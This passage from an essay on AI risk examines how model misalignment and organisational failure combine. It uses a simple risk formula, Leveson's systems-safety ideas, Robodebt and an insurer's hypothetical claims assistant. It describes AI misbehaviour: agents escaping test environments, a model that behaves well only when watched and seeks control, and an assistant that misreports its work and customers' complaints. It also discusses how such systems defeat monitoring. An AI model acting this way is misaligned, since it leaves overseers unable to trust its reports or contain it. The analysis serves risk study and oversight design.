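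Safety engineers often prefer preventing a hazard to adding safeguards against it. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that the most effective methods remove a hazard or make it much less likely without relying on backup components. Backups can introduce faults of their own. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one failed. Every software problem in flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

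The formula also treats a and d as separate, although changing one can change the other. Suppose the better model makes so few mistakes that reviewers pay less attention, as people did in Cymek's experiments, and d falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The chance of harm is then 3.75 per cent instead of 2.5, so half the improvement is lost. If reviewers stopped checking altogether, the chance of harm would return to 5 per cent.

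### Where the formula fails

The formula's larger gap is that it leaves out harmful purposes that a system carries out faithfully. Robodebt's averaging did what its designers intended, so *a* was close to zero for that part of the scheme, and the formula would put the chance of harm close to zero too.

A second term could cover these cases. Let b be the chance that the intended behaviour is itself harmful, and e the chance that the organisation recognises this and stops. If the two problems don't occur together, the chance of harm is a(1 − d) + b(1 − e). With b at 0.04 and e at 0.10, the starting total rises from 5 to 8.6 per cent, and halving a would reduce it only to 6.1 per cent. e is probably lower than d, because the people who would have to stop the system are often the ones who ordered it. Outsiders matter more in such cases. The Australian government changed its position only after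 two challenges in the Federal Court.

Faults that are hard to see cause a different problem, because a single value of d can't show that the organisation stops them less often than obvious ones. In the next table, the 10 per cent chance of misbehaviour consists of 8 percentage points of obvious misbehaviour, which the organisation stops 60 per cent of the time, and 2 points of hidden misbehaviour, which it stops 10 per cent of the time.

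| | Harm from obvious misbehaviour | Harm from hidden misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.2% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Training halves obvious misbehaviour | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring stops 90% of obvious misbehaviour | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Both | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Developers can train away only the faults they find, so the remaining misbehaviour tends to be the kind that people miss. After the training in the second row, the organisation stops only 43 per cent of all misbehaviour, down from 50, although its staff are as careful as before. A company that measured d by planting obvious errors would overestimate how well it handles hidden ones.

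Leveson's theory goes further and judges risk by how strongly the controls enforce the rules that keep a system safe, rather than by the probability of failure. The formula is still useful for comparing two ways of spending money on a familiar, visible fault, but it is a poor guide to new kinds of harm, for which nobody has evidence about a or d.

### The debate over where safety lies

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed organisational failure as a source of catastrophic AI risk, alongside dangers such as malicious use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar division in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers need not share causes or safeguards. They warn against combining the four in one universal risk equation.

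Treating organisational failure as a separate category is useful mainly because it prompts people to look for it. An inspector who tested only whether Robodebt's program followed its specification could have approved the averaging. But people may assign each incident to one category and look no further. OpenAI classed its agents' use of the German wiki as misalignment, which was accurate but did not explain why outsiders had to make it public.

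Others reject the idea that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. Leveson gives the example of a valve in a chemical plant. Engineers can measure how reliably the valve opens, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued similarly in 2024 that AI safety is a property of the setting and not of the model. The insurer's assistant supports their view, since the same model might do no harm at a company that accepted no late claims.

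This argument is right about the final outcome, but it can make the model seem less important than it is. An unreliable valve is worse than a reliable one in almost every plant, and a model that often lies about its work will likewise cause trouble in most companies. Only its developer can retrain it for all of them, so developers still need to test models before anyone knows exactly where they will be used.

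A third view is that good organisation cannot compensate for a badly misaligned model. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Joseph Carlsmith on highly capable systems whose objectives conflict with people's interests and whose strategies may favour gaining more control. If such a system could recognise when people were watching, it could behave well during every inspection. Careful monitoring would then produce a long record of good behaviour, and managers might give the system more freedom as a result. In the formula, d would be close to zero however hard the staff worked.

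The argument is strong against organisations that depend on detecting misbehaviour, but weaker against those that limit what a system can do. A company can deny a model internet access or the ability to make payments without knowing whether it is misaligned, or it can decide not to use the model. These limits make a system less useful, and they can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether organisations can contain a capable system they do not trust, and whether they would accept the loss of usefulness.

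Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt them. They point out that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. Even if the gap is growing, existing safeguards may still be more than adequate, or they may already have been inadequate when the gap was smaller.

### How each failure makes the other worse

A badly organised company is more likely to produce a misaligned model. Its developers need to know which behaviour harms users, but often the people who know this are support staff or testers whom the developers seldom meet. If the developers never learn it, they will train the model on whatever they can measure, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Leveson identifies a similar flaw in engineering, where safety specialists work out what a system must never do but don't properly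 tell the people who design and test the system.

A misaligned model can in turn give the organisation false information. Suppose the insurer asks its assistant to summarise customers' complaints as well as decide claims. If the assistant describes every rejected customer as "late without good reason", the head of claims' weekly report will repeat the error. She may then see the complaints as evidence that the assistant is applying the policy correctly.

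A simpler form of this problem occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators relied on a signal for the position of a valve, but it showed only whether the valve had power, not whether it had moved. Similarly, an AI agent's message that it has finished a task proves only that the agent sent the message. An organisation that relies on such reports can end up discussing false information even if it has a named owner, a clear duty and a regular meeting.

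The insurer would therefore need information that does not pass through the assistant. Each month, an employee could phone twenty customers with rejected claims, ask why they reported their losses late, and compare their answers with the assistant's summaries.
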